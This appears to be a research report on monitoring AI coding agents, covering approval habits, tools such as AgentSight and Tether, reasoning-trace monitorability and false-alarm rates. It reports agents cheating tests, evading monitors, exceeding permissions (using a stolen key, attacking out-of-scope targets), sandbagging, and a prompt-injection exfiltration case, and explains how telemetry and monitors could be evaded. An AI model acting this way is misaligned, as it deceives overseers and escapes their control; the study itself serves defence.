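Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 64 (61%) said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. How carefully developers read code therefore seems to be a poor predictor of how carefully they read permission requests.

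The 61% figure is less damning than it sounds, because it includes anyone who allowed at least one of seven types of action without scrutiny. For single types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. The answers are self-reported, and the sample is not representative, since most respondents came through social media and referrals, and Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 submissions as incomplete, duplicated, too fast or otherwise suspect.

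Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions without close review, so review may be weakest for the agents that do the most. Only 41 of the 203 developers (20%) said they logged or audited their agents' actions. For most of the others, a hasty approval may be the only check before a command runs, with no log to consult afterwards.

An approval in a log is weak evidence that anyone considered the action. If the trace shows that the developer approved the deployment after half a second, they probably did not notice the path of the billing key.

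### AgentSight: matching the model's traffic with the machine's events

A log of 200 events per machine per day is too long for people to read, so something has to pick out the entries worth reviewing. Researchers have built systems that do this by comparing the agent's words or commands with what happens on the machine.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF, which lets small, safety-checked programs run inside the core of the operating system. One program attaches to the encryption library that the agent uses and copies the agent's exchanges with the model in readable form. A second records events such as a process starting, a file opening or a connection. AgentSight links the two streams by following process ancestry, looking for events within a fraction of a second of a model response, and checking whether a filename, address or command in the response reappears in the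 event. Another language model reads the combined record and judges whether the actions fit the task.

In one test, Zheng and colleagues asked an agent to download and build a program. The project's README sent the agent to a web page with hidden instructions, disguised as a build step, to read the machine's list of user accounts and send it to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the actions as inconsistent with the stated goal. This is encouraging, but the evaluation consists of three case studies and gives no detection rate or false alarm rate. The second model also reads text that an attacker may have written, so the attacker could try to mislead it with planted instructions too.

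Tasks took only 2.9% longer on average with AgentSight, ranging from 0.4% for compiling a project to 4.9% for writing code, based on three runs of each task with and without it. The second model presumably adds a separate charge.

Zheng and colleagues describe the copied traffic as the agent's intent. This overstates what can be read from the traffic, because Anthropic's current models send their full reasoning only in encrypted form.

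### Tether: rules about what a command does

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule engine of the same name, which avoids having a model judge the agent. In the paper's example, a company wants to keep an inventory file private but lets its agent upload status reports to GitHub.

1. The agent uploads a harmless report. Tether allows this.
2. The agent copies the inventory over the report. Tether allows this too, but it now labels the report as sensitive.
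3. The agent runs the same upload command as in step 1. Tether blocks it.

A rule that only compared the text of commands would have to treat the two uploads alike.

To find out what a command does, Tether runs it on a disposable layer over the real file system and records its system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open files, start processes and so on. A local proxy holds any outgoing network requests. Tether translates the system calls into simple actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and checks them against the rules. If they pass, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise, it discards both. Because Tether decides before a command takes effect, the detection lag is effectively zero for the commands it can handle, and it limits the agent as well as monitoring it.

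The rules are written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Sistla and colleagues used Lean to prove, for example, that no permitted sequence of actions can send a file labelled secret to an outside server. The proof holds only if Tether translates the system calls correctly, which they could test but not prove. In early trials, another model instructed to get past Tether succeeded in 40% of attempts. After two rounds of repairs to Tether, the model failed every time, though there were only ten tasks.

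They then replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks and compared Tether with Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews commands before they run.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked, out of 344 | Harmless runs blocked, out of 1,590 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto mode, given Tether's rules | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

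The 74 cases are all harmless runs that Tether stopped:

- **50 runs** edited a protected file that the task had not mentioned, often while installing a package.
- **17 runs** read files labelled secret or sensitive.
- **7 runs** contacted an outside server that the task had not declared.

Sistla and colleagues argue that Tether should have refused the unrequested edits and undeclared servers, as it did, and suggest that it could ask the user instead. That is a fair reading of the rules, but a developer whose package fails to install will still regard the refusal as a false alarm. The 17 reads are a harder problem because system calls do not show whether an agent used the contents of a file it opened. If an agent searches the whole disk for a word with `grep -r`, `grep` opens every file, including the secret ones. Tether treats their contents as used and blocks later actions. These runs are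 only about 1% of the harmless ones, but Sistla and colleagues see no way to remove the error while relying on system calls.

The perfect detection rate needs more caution. It covers only runs in which Tether could trace every action, which excludes those with background processes or database queries. Sistla and colleagues used a language model to help refine the rules, testing them repeatedly on runs from the benchmarks, so they would probably do worse on new attacks. Among the other runs they could replay, they judged that 28.2% in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other would require a person or a program to read the content. For example, an agent can write a subtle flaw into a file it is supposed to edit without breaking any rule about files or servers.

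Tether is also not ready for ordinary use. Its tracing tool slowed the experiments, though Sistla and colleagues did not measure by how much. It can also read encrypted web requests only when they go to the simulated services in the tests.

### EPISTEME: asking the agent for a purpose

System calls could show that the agent opened the billing key, but not why. EPISTEME, a harness built by Bobadilla and colleagues, runs a shell command only after the model has declared what kind of action it is and given a reason of at least 20 characters. The model chooses from seven kinds, three of which are supposed to change nothing, such as collecting information or testing a hypothesis. The harness compares the files before and after each call, and if a command declared as read-only has changed a file, it records a contradiction. The harness keeps its journal outside the agent's sandbox, so the agent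 cannot edit it.

The tests used the impossible coding tasks described earlier, on which two models cheated in 49 of 400 runs. The journal revealed 44 of these (90%), but only because the model had stated the cheating in its reasons. One reason, for instance, described a "hardcoded lookup table of expected values" to pass the tests. Checking declarations against effects found contradictions in only 3 runs, and the stated reasons had already revealed the cheating in those.

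This is partly because most of the cheating went through the file-editing tools. The harness itself assigns the kind of action for those tools, so the agent made no declaration that its actions could contradict. Requiring the agent to declare file edits too would extend the check, but it would still miss code that is correctly declared as a change and passes a test by cheating.

The result counts against relying on actions alone, because the models' stated reasons exposed far more cheating than the comparison with effects did. It gives some support to the third view, although a short stated reason is much less than a full reasoning trace. The result may also depend on the models having had no cause to hide anything. A model told to conceal its cheating could give an unremarkable reason, and in the five runs that escaped detection, the reasons were vague or described only the fault in the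 test. The raters saw only reasons from runs with cheating, so nobody knows how often they would have mistaken an innocent reason for a confession.

A company also needs a harness that requires these declarations. Customers of a finished product such as Cursor cannot easily add a required field to its built-in tools.

### When the record comes from the program being watched

Telemetry, hooks and session files all depend on the agent's harness. Zhang and colleagues list tampering with telemetry among the ways to attack an application built on a language model. In Claude Code, a settings file inside a repository can turn off the export of events unless the administrator or the user's launch settings have fixed that option. On Elastic's Macs, a developer can edit the hook's log before it leaves the machine, and a developer with administrator rights can remove the hook. An agent working under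 that developer's account may be able to do the same.

An agent could tamper with the harness's log, but not merely by writing something untrue, because the harness records the tool calls it actually executes. The agent would have to edit a file or stop a process, and the log may capture that action first. Last9's *Claude Code*, a guide from a company that sells monitoring software, gives five seconds as the default interval for sending events, so an agent has little time to alter the record of what it has just done. Administrators can also fix the settings centrally, including the collector's address.

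Hernández and Lo Prete prefer to record from the operating system, where the agent's own settings have no effect. One of their rules fires as soon as somebody starts an agent with a flag that turns off its safety controls, before the agent has run any command. They don't report a measured detection rate, and their employer sells the rules. An agent with administrator rights might still be able to stop the recorder, but keeping both operating system records and hook records makes a gap in either easier to spot. If the operating system records show Cursor starting shells on a machine that has sent no hook events all day, something is wrong with the hooks.

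Missing records will often have a mundane cause. Elastic's first rollout of Cursor hooks looked successful on every machine but collected nothing, because Cursor loads hooks only when it starts and nobody had restarted it. If a hook crashes, Cursor by default lets the action proceed, so the developer can keep working but the action isn't recorded. Hooks that a company distributes through its Cursor account also don't cover developers who log in with a personal account.

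### When the agent runs at the vendor

None of the local methods works for a session on the vendor's machines, because the customer's laptop has no agent process tree to follow and the hooks installed there never run.

The customer can still ask for the vendor's telemetry. For Claude Code's cloud sessions, Anthropic lets an administrator put the telemetry settings in the organisation's central settings or add them to the cloud environment as variables. Sessions started from a shared chat channel receive only the environment variables. Anyone who uses the environment can read these variables, so they should not include a password for the telemetry collector. The environment's network rules must also let the session reach the collector. Each event then carries an identifier that links it to the session's transcript.

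That is a decent action record, but it depends on the vendor's software at every step, and the customer has no operating-system events of its own to compare it with. A customer that wants an independent check would have to run the sessions on its own machines or rely on what its code host and cloud provider recorded.

### Private material in the logs

Kramer wrote Blacklight partly to show security testers how much an intruder could learn from session files. The files can reveal passwords mentioned in prompts, internal addresses, deployment procedures and which projects someone is working on. The agents' login tokens are often stored nearby. A company that copies every transcript to a central server would create an attractive target for intruders and a detailed record of how each employee works.

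Elastic and OpenAI differ in how much they record. Elastic leaves out prompts and file contents, restricts access to its log to a small team, and told employees before the rollout what it would collect. OpenAI collects much more from its own staff. In a note on a change to Codex's code, Lin describes the company's internal security logs as deliberately rich in content, with tool arguments, outputs and sometimes the user's text.

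Elastic's choice reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a command line can contain a password, as one did in the case of the tunnels on the Mac. A company could compromise by logging commands centrally and collecting the session file only when an alert justifies it. In the deployment case, the log would show that the agent used the billing key, and the session file on the laptop might show why, if nobody had deleted it.

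## The case for requiring access to the reasoning

Even a complete session file might not show whether the agent that used the billing key mistook it for a spare or knew that it belonged to another project. A mistaken agent may only need clearer instructions, while an agent that knowingly exceeds its permissions may do so again wherever it finds a key. People who hold the third view think that only the reasoning trace can show which it was, and that an organisation should therefore insist on seeing it.

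### What actions leave open

The same action can serve different ends. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026, difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise. It often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. In some of those runs, its reasoning trace showed that it had recognised the replies as automated. A record of its actions alone would look the same whether or not Astra believed it had permission.

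Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is even harder to recognise. An agent that cannot fix a bug and one that chooses not to may leave identical code. OpenAI acknowledges that a monitor would struggle to tell the two apart from their actions alone, although it expects many highly destructive acts to be recognisable without the reasoning.

A plan that the agent never carries out has no effects to monitor. Suppose the agent notices the billing key and considers using it, but the developer grants the missing permission first. Neither the cloud log nor the action record would show that the agent had considered using the key. Someone who read the trace would see this and could move the key before the next session. A trace also comes before the action it leads to, so a monitor that read it immediately could in principle prevent the action.

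### The argument in terms of information

Information theory offers a precise version of this argument. Let Y be the property that a monitor should detect, such as whether the agent knew it lacked permission. Let A be the agent's actions and Z its reasoning. The mutual information I(Y;A) measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about Y, on average. The total information from actions and reasoning together is:

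I(Y;A,Z) = I(Y;A) + I(Y;Z|A)

The last term is what the reasoning adds for someone who already knows the actions. It can't be negative, so an ideal monitor never does worse by seeing the reasoning as well.

To see how large this term can be, imagine a set of sessions with the same actions, including the use of the billing key. In half of them, the agent knew it lacked permission. The actions leave one bit of uncertainty about whether the agent knew, the same as a fair coin toss. If the trace always shows whether it knew, the reasoning adds the full bit. If the trace shows this knowledge in 80% of the sessions where the agent had it, and in none of the others, the reasoning adds about 0.61 bits.

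The reasoning trace adds no information if the actions already settle the question. For example, a monitor can tell from the actions alone whether an agent force-pushed to the main branch. The trace also adds almost no information if it reads much the same whether or not the property being checked is present, for example because the model wrote almost nothing down. A summary of the trace cannot add more information than the full trace, so customers who receive summaries get at most the same benefit and possibly much less.

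The formula describes an ideal monitor. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) examine why real monitors fall short. They assume that the monitored property, such as whether code cheats its tests, depends only on the prompt and the final output. An ideal monitor that has seen the output then gains nothing from the reasoning, so they instead compare a monitor that sees the prompt and the reasoning with one that sees only the prompt. They prove that seeing the reasoning raises accuracy by at most √(2 × I(Y;Z|X)), where X is the prompt.

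They also prove that the reasoning must carry some information about the output to help the monitor, but that this is not enough. For example, a trace might reveal which programming library the agent is about to use but not whether it will cheat.

Anwar and colleagues attribute a real monitor's shortfall to two kinds of error. An information gap occurs when the monitor misreads the reasoning and so fails to predict what the agent will do. Elicitation error occurs when the monitor predicts the output correctly but misjudges whether it has the property being monitored. They expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, observed a similar misjudgement when it used OpenAI's GPT-4o as a monitor. GPT-4o detected that an agent had run a program that looks for security weaknesses, but treated this as part of the assigned task.

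Using the agent's own model as the monitor removes the information gap. But a fault that makes the model misbehave as an agent may also make it approve that misbehaviour as a monitor.

### Tests with and without the reasoning

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour, and presents 13 evaluations of it across 24 test environments. Some change one thing in the agent's surroundings, such as by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the agent's answer. Others use problems with few possible solutions and check whether the monitor can identify the steps the agent took. The rest concern a measurable property of the result, such as whether the agent cheated on a coding task.

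OpenAI's score combines the detection rate with the share of ordinary cases that the monitor does not flag. The rule for pushes in the earlier example had a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, so it would score roughly 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, even though 99 of its 107 alerts were false. The score is therefore better for comparing monitors than for predicting how many of their alerts will be false.

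In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors limited to actions and outputs. Agents that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Extra computing time helped the monitor more when it could see the reasoning. But the results varied by topic, and monitorability was very low in one test of whether models adjust their answers to please the user.

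OpenAI asked its models follow-up questions after they had finished, such as whether they had done anything questionable. This helped the monitor, but less so when it saw only the model's reply and not the new reasoning behind it. Customers can question an agent in the same way, as Crane did after the PocketOS deletion, but they usually see only the reply, which is the less informative part of the response.

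METR's prototype, published in January 2026, is closer to how a monitor would be used in practice. Each agent received one of six main tasks, such as looking up an election result, and one of nine secret side tasks, such as installing a program with a known security flaw. The agent had to complete both without alerting a monitor that knew only about the main task. METR set each monitor's threshold to flag 5% of innocent runs, then averaged the detection rates of several monitors on runs where the agent had completed its side task.

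Access to GPT-5's reasoning raised the share of these runs that the monitors caught from 52% to 80% on average. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 72% to 78%. METR had only summaries of Claude's reasoning, which may explain the smaller gain, but the monitors also had less room to improve because their rate for Claude was already high. The two models' figures come from different sets of runs, so comparing them does not show how much less useful a summary is than the full reasoning.

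METR's post gives two different sizes for the gain with GPT-5. The opening summary puts it at over 50 percentage points, while the body puts it at about 28. The list of corrections explains the difference:

| Version of the GPT-5 figures | Reasoning hidden | Reasoning shown | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As first published | 39% | 92% | 53 points |
| After the correction of 27 January 2026 | 30% | 88% | 58 points |
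| After the correction of 23 July 2026 | 52% | 80% | 28 points |

The summary matches the older figures, and METR seems not to have updated it in July. The smaller gain is the one to use.

Even 28 points is a large improvement, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the choice of side tasks. As the monitor, GPT-5 caught nearly every run in which the agent installed and ran a security tool, because those actions were conspicuous. Most of the runs it missed were ones where the agent could do nearly all of the side task in its reasoning, such as counting the odd numbers in a list, and then write a short answer in a file. A test with more tasks of this kind would make access to the reasoning look more valuable.

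METR had also instructed the agents to do the side tasks, so they had an obvious reason to mention those tasks in their reasoning. An agent that drifted into unwanted behaviour on its own might write something less revealing. METR did not try to get the agents to conceal their reasoning either, so the result is better evidence about careless agents than about agents determined to hide what they are doing. The thresholds are also uncertain, because even with 120 innocent runs, a 5% threshold depends on about six of them.

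### How OpenAI monitors its own coding agents

OpenAI reads its agents' reasoning during real work as well as in tests. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes the system as of March 2026. The monitor, built with GPT-5.4 Thinking, received the full history of each session, including the reasoning, the tool calls and their outputs. It reviewed each session within 30 minutes of it ending, assigned a category and a severity, and sent suspicious cases to people.

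In five months, the system covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations raised alerts of moderate severity, many of them from OpenAI staff testing the system, and no real conversation reached the highest level. That is fewer than one such alert per 10,000 sessions, few enough for a company of OpenAI's size to review by hand. The system flagged every case that employees had reported by other routes, along with some that nobody had reported.

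After being refused access, one agent tried several ways around the restriction before switching to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this behavior. Changing them made such incidents less frequent but did not end them.

These results don't include a detection rate, and OpenAI says it cannot confidently measure how much misbehaviour the monitor misses in real work. Matching every employee report is a modest standard, because employees report only what they notice and are likely to miss well-hidden misbehaviour. The monitor also scored perfectly on a separate sabotage test, but OpenAI describes that test as easier than real use in several respects.

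Less than 0.1% of the traffic fell outside the system, mostly from bespoke or local setups. This gap is small for OpenAI, although 0.1% of 20 million sessions would be 20,000. But customers often run agents locally, on developers' laptops.

OpenAI tightened its internal controls after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. It now monitors all of Astra's tool use inside the company, including during training and evaluations. OpenAI also re-ran the last step of 54,218 past internal coding tasks with simulated tools. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's results (0.063%) at the second-highest severity level, compared with 73 (0.135%) for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

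OpenAI describes four of Astra's flagged cases, and a good action record would have shown all of them. In one, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. In another, it changed a deployment script so that unreviewed code could go live. The reasoning may have helped the monitor judge how serious these acts were, but these examples do not show that the monitor needed the reasoning to find them.

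### Why a customer cannot copy this

If a vendor withholds the raw reasoning, its customers cannot give it to a monitor. They could still have a model review messages, tool calls and any summaries, which would resemble OpenAI's system but lack the reasoning that the third view considers essential. They would also have to pay for the reviews, and OpenAI describes the computing cost of monitoring Astra's external use as significant. OpenAI can retrain the model when it finds a recurring fault, but customers can usually change only the instructions and permissions.

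One way around this is to use a model that returns its full reasoning. OpenAI's tests included three such models from other developers: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model. A company that chose its agents for this reason might have to accept weaker performance on the work.

Another option is to rely on the vendor. OpenAI now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, with a system that parallels its internal one, so it can check the reasoning even though the customer cannot. But a monitor that looks for behaviour a reasonable user would object to may miss breaches of the customer's own rules, such as which project may use the billing key. A customer could ask the vendor for alerts about its own sessions, with a short explanation of each. That would protect the vendor's reasoning traces while giving the customer some of their benefit, though the customer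 would have to trust the alerts.

### How reliable the traces are

Access would be worth much less if the reasoning were incomplete or misleading. Researchers distinguish faithful reasoning traces, which report what influenced the model, from monitorable ones. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) explains that a trace is monitorable if a monitor can detect a specified behaviour from it. A trace can leave out many influences and still reveal the behaviour the monitor is looking for.

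OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published on 3 September 2026, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI added that the most worrying results came from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

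Most of the decline occurred because Astra wrote shorter traces than Sol, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared traces of similar length, the gap was much smaller for longer ones. In some tests, however, even Astra's longer traces gave a plausible justification for an answer without mentioning the hint that had influenced it. In coding tests, Astra sometimes described a way of cheating as ordinary code cleanup.

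Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning down. OpenAI cites results from the AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of the tasks it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. If a model can misbehave without writing down its reasoning, a monitor can check only its actions.

OpenAI measures a model's control over its reasoning by giving it a problem along with an instruction about the reasoning trace, such as using only lowercase letters. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. This trend is worrying because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also shape it to mislead a monitor. However, *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compares 12 models and finds that the relationship between control and monitorability depends on the kind of instruction and the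 evaluation.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning needed for a hard task inside unrelated text. If that finding holds, evasion may be largely limited to misbehaviour simple enough to need no written reasoning. A coding agent can still do plenty of damage this way, since deleting a database may take a single command.

The causes of the change are uncertain, though OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it during training. Anwar and colleagues showed with a small model that such pressure can make traces misleading. They trained the model on difficult maths problems with a faulty grader that accepted any negative answer, and rewarded it when a monitor found no sign of cheating in its reasoning. The model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then give a cheating answer. Adding a reward for reasoning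 that helped to predict the answer reduced the problem. They also found that traces could become less revealing without such pressure, so a vendor's promise not to grade the reasoning is not a complete safeguard.

Others suspect that Astra's architecture explains its greater control over its reasoning traces, though OpenAI is quite confident that it does not. Astra reportedly uses looped transformers, which pass each token through the same layers several times and can therefore do more computation without writing it out. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorable reasoning.

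*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, October 2026) gives some support to both sides. The researchers varied the number of loops in two small models from the Ouro family. When they told the smaller model to conceal a hint that had led to its answer, its monitorability score on logic problems fell from 77.9% with four loops to 41.8% with eight. Monitorability fell on three of their eight tasks and stayed fairly stable on the other five. They found no evidence that looped models are generally less monitorable than comparable models without loops. The Ouro models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so these results may be weak evidence about a model as capable as Astra.

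The decline in monitorability from Sol to Astra means that a customer who negotiates the right to read the reasoning trace may still not get a useful one. The contract could also require the vendor to report how monitorable each new model is, and to give notice before switching the customer to a less monitorable one.

### Monitors that read only the actions

Some researchers prefer not to depend on an agent's reasoning. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, argue that reasoning traces can be unfaithful or illegible, and that future models may not produce readable ones. They built monitors that see the user's messages, the tool calls and the outputs, and that rate how suspicious each session is on a scale from 1 to 10. They chose the monitors' instructions using 2,000 sessions generated by language models.

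They then tested the monitors on 7,500 sessions in which GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked in real software environments. In half of the sessions, the agent had completed a secret harmful task, such as adding a hidden administrator account. A monitor's score is its average detection rate as the false alarm rate varies from 0 to 20%, so guessing scores 0.1 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The best monitors chosen with each of two sets of invented sessions scored 0.853 and 0.866.

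This is a strong result for monitors without access to reasoning, but the test favoured them in some ways. Storf and colleagues chose clearly egregious tasks and excluded sessions in which the agent tried the harmful task and failed, which removed about 49% of the sessions with a harmful task. The score is also averaged over false alarm rates up to 20%, so it cannot be compared directly with METR's detection rates at a 5% false alarm rate.

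Further work on the instructions brought little improvement. Choosing instructions using sessions from the same kinds of environment as the test did not help either, so the difference between invented and real sessions probably doesn't fully explain this. The monitors may have reached the limit of what can be inferred from actions, which would support the third view, or they may have used the available information poorly. They tended to miss sessions where the agent gave a plausible technical justification for a harmful act, which is compatible with both explanations.

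OpenAI's newest sabotage test provides another reason to monitor an agent's actions even when its reasoning is available. OpenAI gave Astra a real coding task and a hidden sabotage task in a reconstruction of OpenAI's own systems, and told it to avoid detection. Monitors that could see the actions caught significantly more sabotage than monitors that saw only the reasoning. When monitors had the full record, Astra almost never evaded the most sensitive one, although it sometimes avoided the top-priority alert that would have paged OpenAI's security team.

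This is the opposite of the usual result in OpenAI's broader set of evaluations, where monitors that saw only actions did worst, even with Astra. The results probably differ because the monitors were looking for different things. Many of the broader tests concern why a model gave an answer, which its actions may not show. Sabotage has to change something, so much of the evidence is in the actions, and an agent trying to hide has a reason to keep its reasoning uninformative.

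In all of these studies, the "actions" that monitors read include the agent's individual tool calls, their results and the surrounding messages, which is much more than downstream effects. A customer could give a monitor the same material by keeping full session files. A company with only GitHub's audit log, CloudTrail and its network records would have far less to give a monitor and should not expect these detection rates.

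## False alarms, and the case for limiting what an agent can reach

METR allowed its monitors to flag 5% of innocent runs. At that rate, a company whose agents run 10,000 sessions a day would get about 500 false alerts daily, far more than a small security team could investigate. Unwanted behaviour often looks like ordinary agent work, which limits how far a monitor can reduce the number of false alerts.

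### Ordinary work that sets off alarms

The most direct evidence comes from *When AI agents look like attackers* by Sophos, which sells security software that blocks suspicious behaviour on its customers' computers. Sophos searched seven days of records from Windows machines in June 2026 for cases where a coding agent, or a program the agent had started, triggered a blocking rule. It counted affected machines rather than individual alerts.

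Rules against credential access, which covers attempts to get at stored passwords and keys, made up 56.2% of the blocked activity. Rules against execution, which covers running code in ways that attackers favour, made up another 28.8%. Sophos describes several of the cases:

| Agent | What it did | Apparent purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code with GStack, a popular set of add-on skills | Decrypted data that the browser had stored | Automating a browser session |
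| Claude Code with its permission prompts turned off | Closed the browser, ran a script that read its saved credentials, and listed the logins saved in Windows | Unknown |
| Codex | Tried to download a file with two Windows utilities that attackers often misuse | Installing Python from its official site |
| Cursor | Wrote a script into the folder of programs that run when Windows starts | Probably launching an application, though Sophos could not confirm this |

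Sophos calls the GStack case almost certainly benign but still thinks the rule was right to fire, because a password thief would run much the same command. It considers listing saved logins suspicious enough by itself to bring in an analyst. So "false alarm" is a slightly awkward label for some of these cases. The developer may have wanted the result without knowing that the agent would open a password store to get it.

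The figures cover one week and one vendor's customers, and The Hacker News cautions that they are not a census of the industry. Sophos says the shift is not large yet. It does not give the number of machines, or the number of sessions in which no rule fired, so readers cannot calculate a false alarm rate from its data. The published shares could come from as few as 73 machines, with credential alerts on 41 and execution alerts on 21, though the real total could be much larger.

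Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviews 86 investigations that reached human analysts in the year to June 2026 and were tagged as involving AI. Of these, 34 were real attacks, 25 involved harmless AI developer tools that had set off behavioural rules, and 27 mentioned AI only incidentally. Most of the attacks used fake copies of AI software, so the figure of 34 doesn't measure how often genuine agents misbehave. The 25 harmless cases show that harmless agent activity can get through automatic filtering and take up an analyst's time.

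### How many alerts would be true?

Let b be the share of sessions that are unwanted, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. Out of N sessions, N × b are unwanted, and a share d of those raise an alert. The other N × (1 − b) are ordinary, and a share f of those raise one too. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts gives:

share of alerts that are true = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

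Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions a day, of which one is unwanted. Its monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%, which would be a good result in most of the tests described so far. On an average day it raises 0.9 true alerts and about 100 false ones:

0.9 / (0.9 + 99.99) ≈ 0.9%

About one alert in 112, or 0.9%, would involve a real problem. Detecting every real problem would raise that share only to 1%, but cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 8%.

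*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this reasoning to computer security. The fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare the event is. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log entries a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten entries. If a detector flagged every intrusion entry and wrongly flagged only one ordinary entry in 100,000, a third of its alarms would still be false. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be true.

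Axelsson was also concerned about the person reading the alarms. No one had studied this experimentally in computer security, so he relied on research into operators of power stations, paper mills and ships. He concluded that most of them would have stopped trusting an alarm well before it was wrong half the time. False alarms therefore waste operators' time and may also lead them to ignore a true alarm. Erbacher (2022) argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the field still has no clear understanding of what counts as a low false alarm rate.

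Large security companies partly avoid this problem by filtering events in many stages. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes a two-week period in which simple matching, machine-learning models and rules for merging duplicates reduced 11.8 trillion events to 81,573 serious alerts, fewer than 50 for each organisation. A low volume of alerts is therefore achievable, but the figures do not show how many real threats the filters discarded.

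### How rare is unwanted behaviour?

The answer depends heavily on the assumption that one session in 10,000 is unwanted. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 transcripts of real coding sessions from a public dataset and from its researchers' own agents. In the public dataset, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening monitoring or review without permission. Severe overselling, such as declaring an unfinished task done, appeared in 1.8% of sessions.

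If 1.9% of sessions are unwanted, the same monitor's alerts are much more reliable. It would raise 171 true alerts and 98 false ones a day, so about 64% would be true. The company would then have to decide what to do about 171 agents a day that had skipped a check.

These rates come from judges built for the study, which can also make mistakes. If they wrongly flagged just 1% of ordinary sessions, about half of the 1.9% would be errors, so false alarms can distort the measured base rate too.

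More serious behaviour is probably much rarer. OpenAI's internal monitor, for instance, raised fewer than one moderate alert per 10,000 sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an intermediate rate. Anthropic took sessions that its safety systems had already flagged and used a model to search them for serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. The model found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, and in 2.4% of those where a classifier (a model that sorts actions into permitted and forbidden) approved them. For a reviewer looking only for such harm, more than nine in ten flags would have been false alarms. The safety systems may have been designed to flag other things too, so these rates are only a rough guide to how such alerts perform.

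A company therefore needs to decide what it is looking for before it can judge whether its false alarm rate is acceptable. A rate that is acceptable for a monitor that looks for skipped tests could make a monitor that looks for stolen customer records useless.

### Why agreement between signals can mislead

One remedy is to act only when several signals agree. Suppose the company adds a second signal with the same detection and false alarm rates, and the two are independent within each kind of session, ordinary or unwanted, meaning that one firing doesn't change the chance that the other fires. Both would then fire in 1% × 1% = 0.01% of ordinary sessions.

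| Signals that must all fire | Unwanted sessions caught | False alerts per day | Share of alerts that are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 90% | About 100 | 0.9% |
| Two | 81% | About 1 | 45% |
| Three | 73% | About 1 every 100 days | 99% |

Each signal multiplies the odds that a session is unwanted by 90, the ratio of the two rates. The odds start at 1 to 9,999, so a session with three signals is probably unwanted. But requiring all three means the company misses more than a quarter of the unwanted sessions.

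The table is the best argument for monitoring effects. An organisation already has logs from its repositories, cloud accounts, network and deployments, and it could combine four mediocre signals from them into an excellent one if the signals were independent. But signals from a single agent session rarely are, because one decision by the agent can set off several of them.

The Codex case in the Sophos data shows how a harmless task can cause false alarms. To install Python, Codex tried to download it with a Windows utility called certutil, and a rule blocked the attempt. Codex tried several variations over about ten minutes, then switched to another utility, bitsadmin, which a different rule blocked. An analyst would have seen two kinds of alert and a change of method after a block. Sophos says such a change used to distinguish a live intruder from a simple script.

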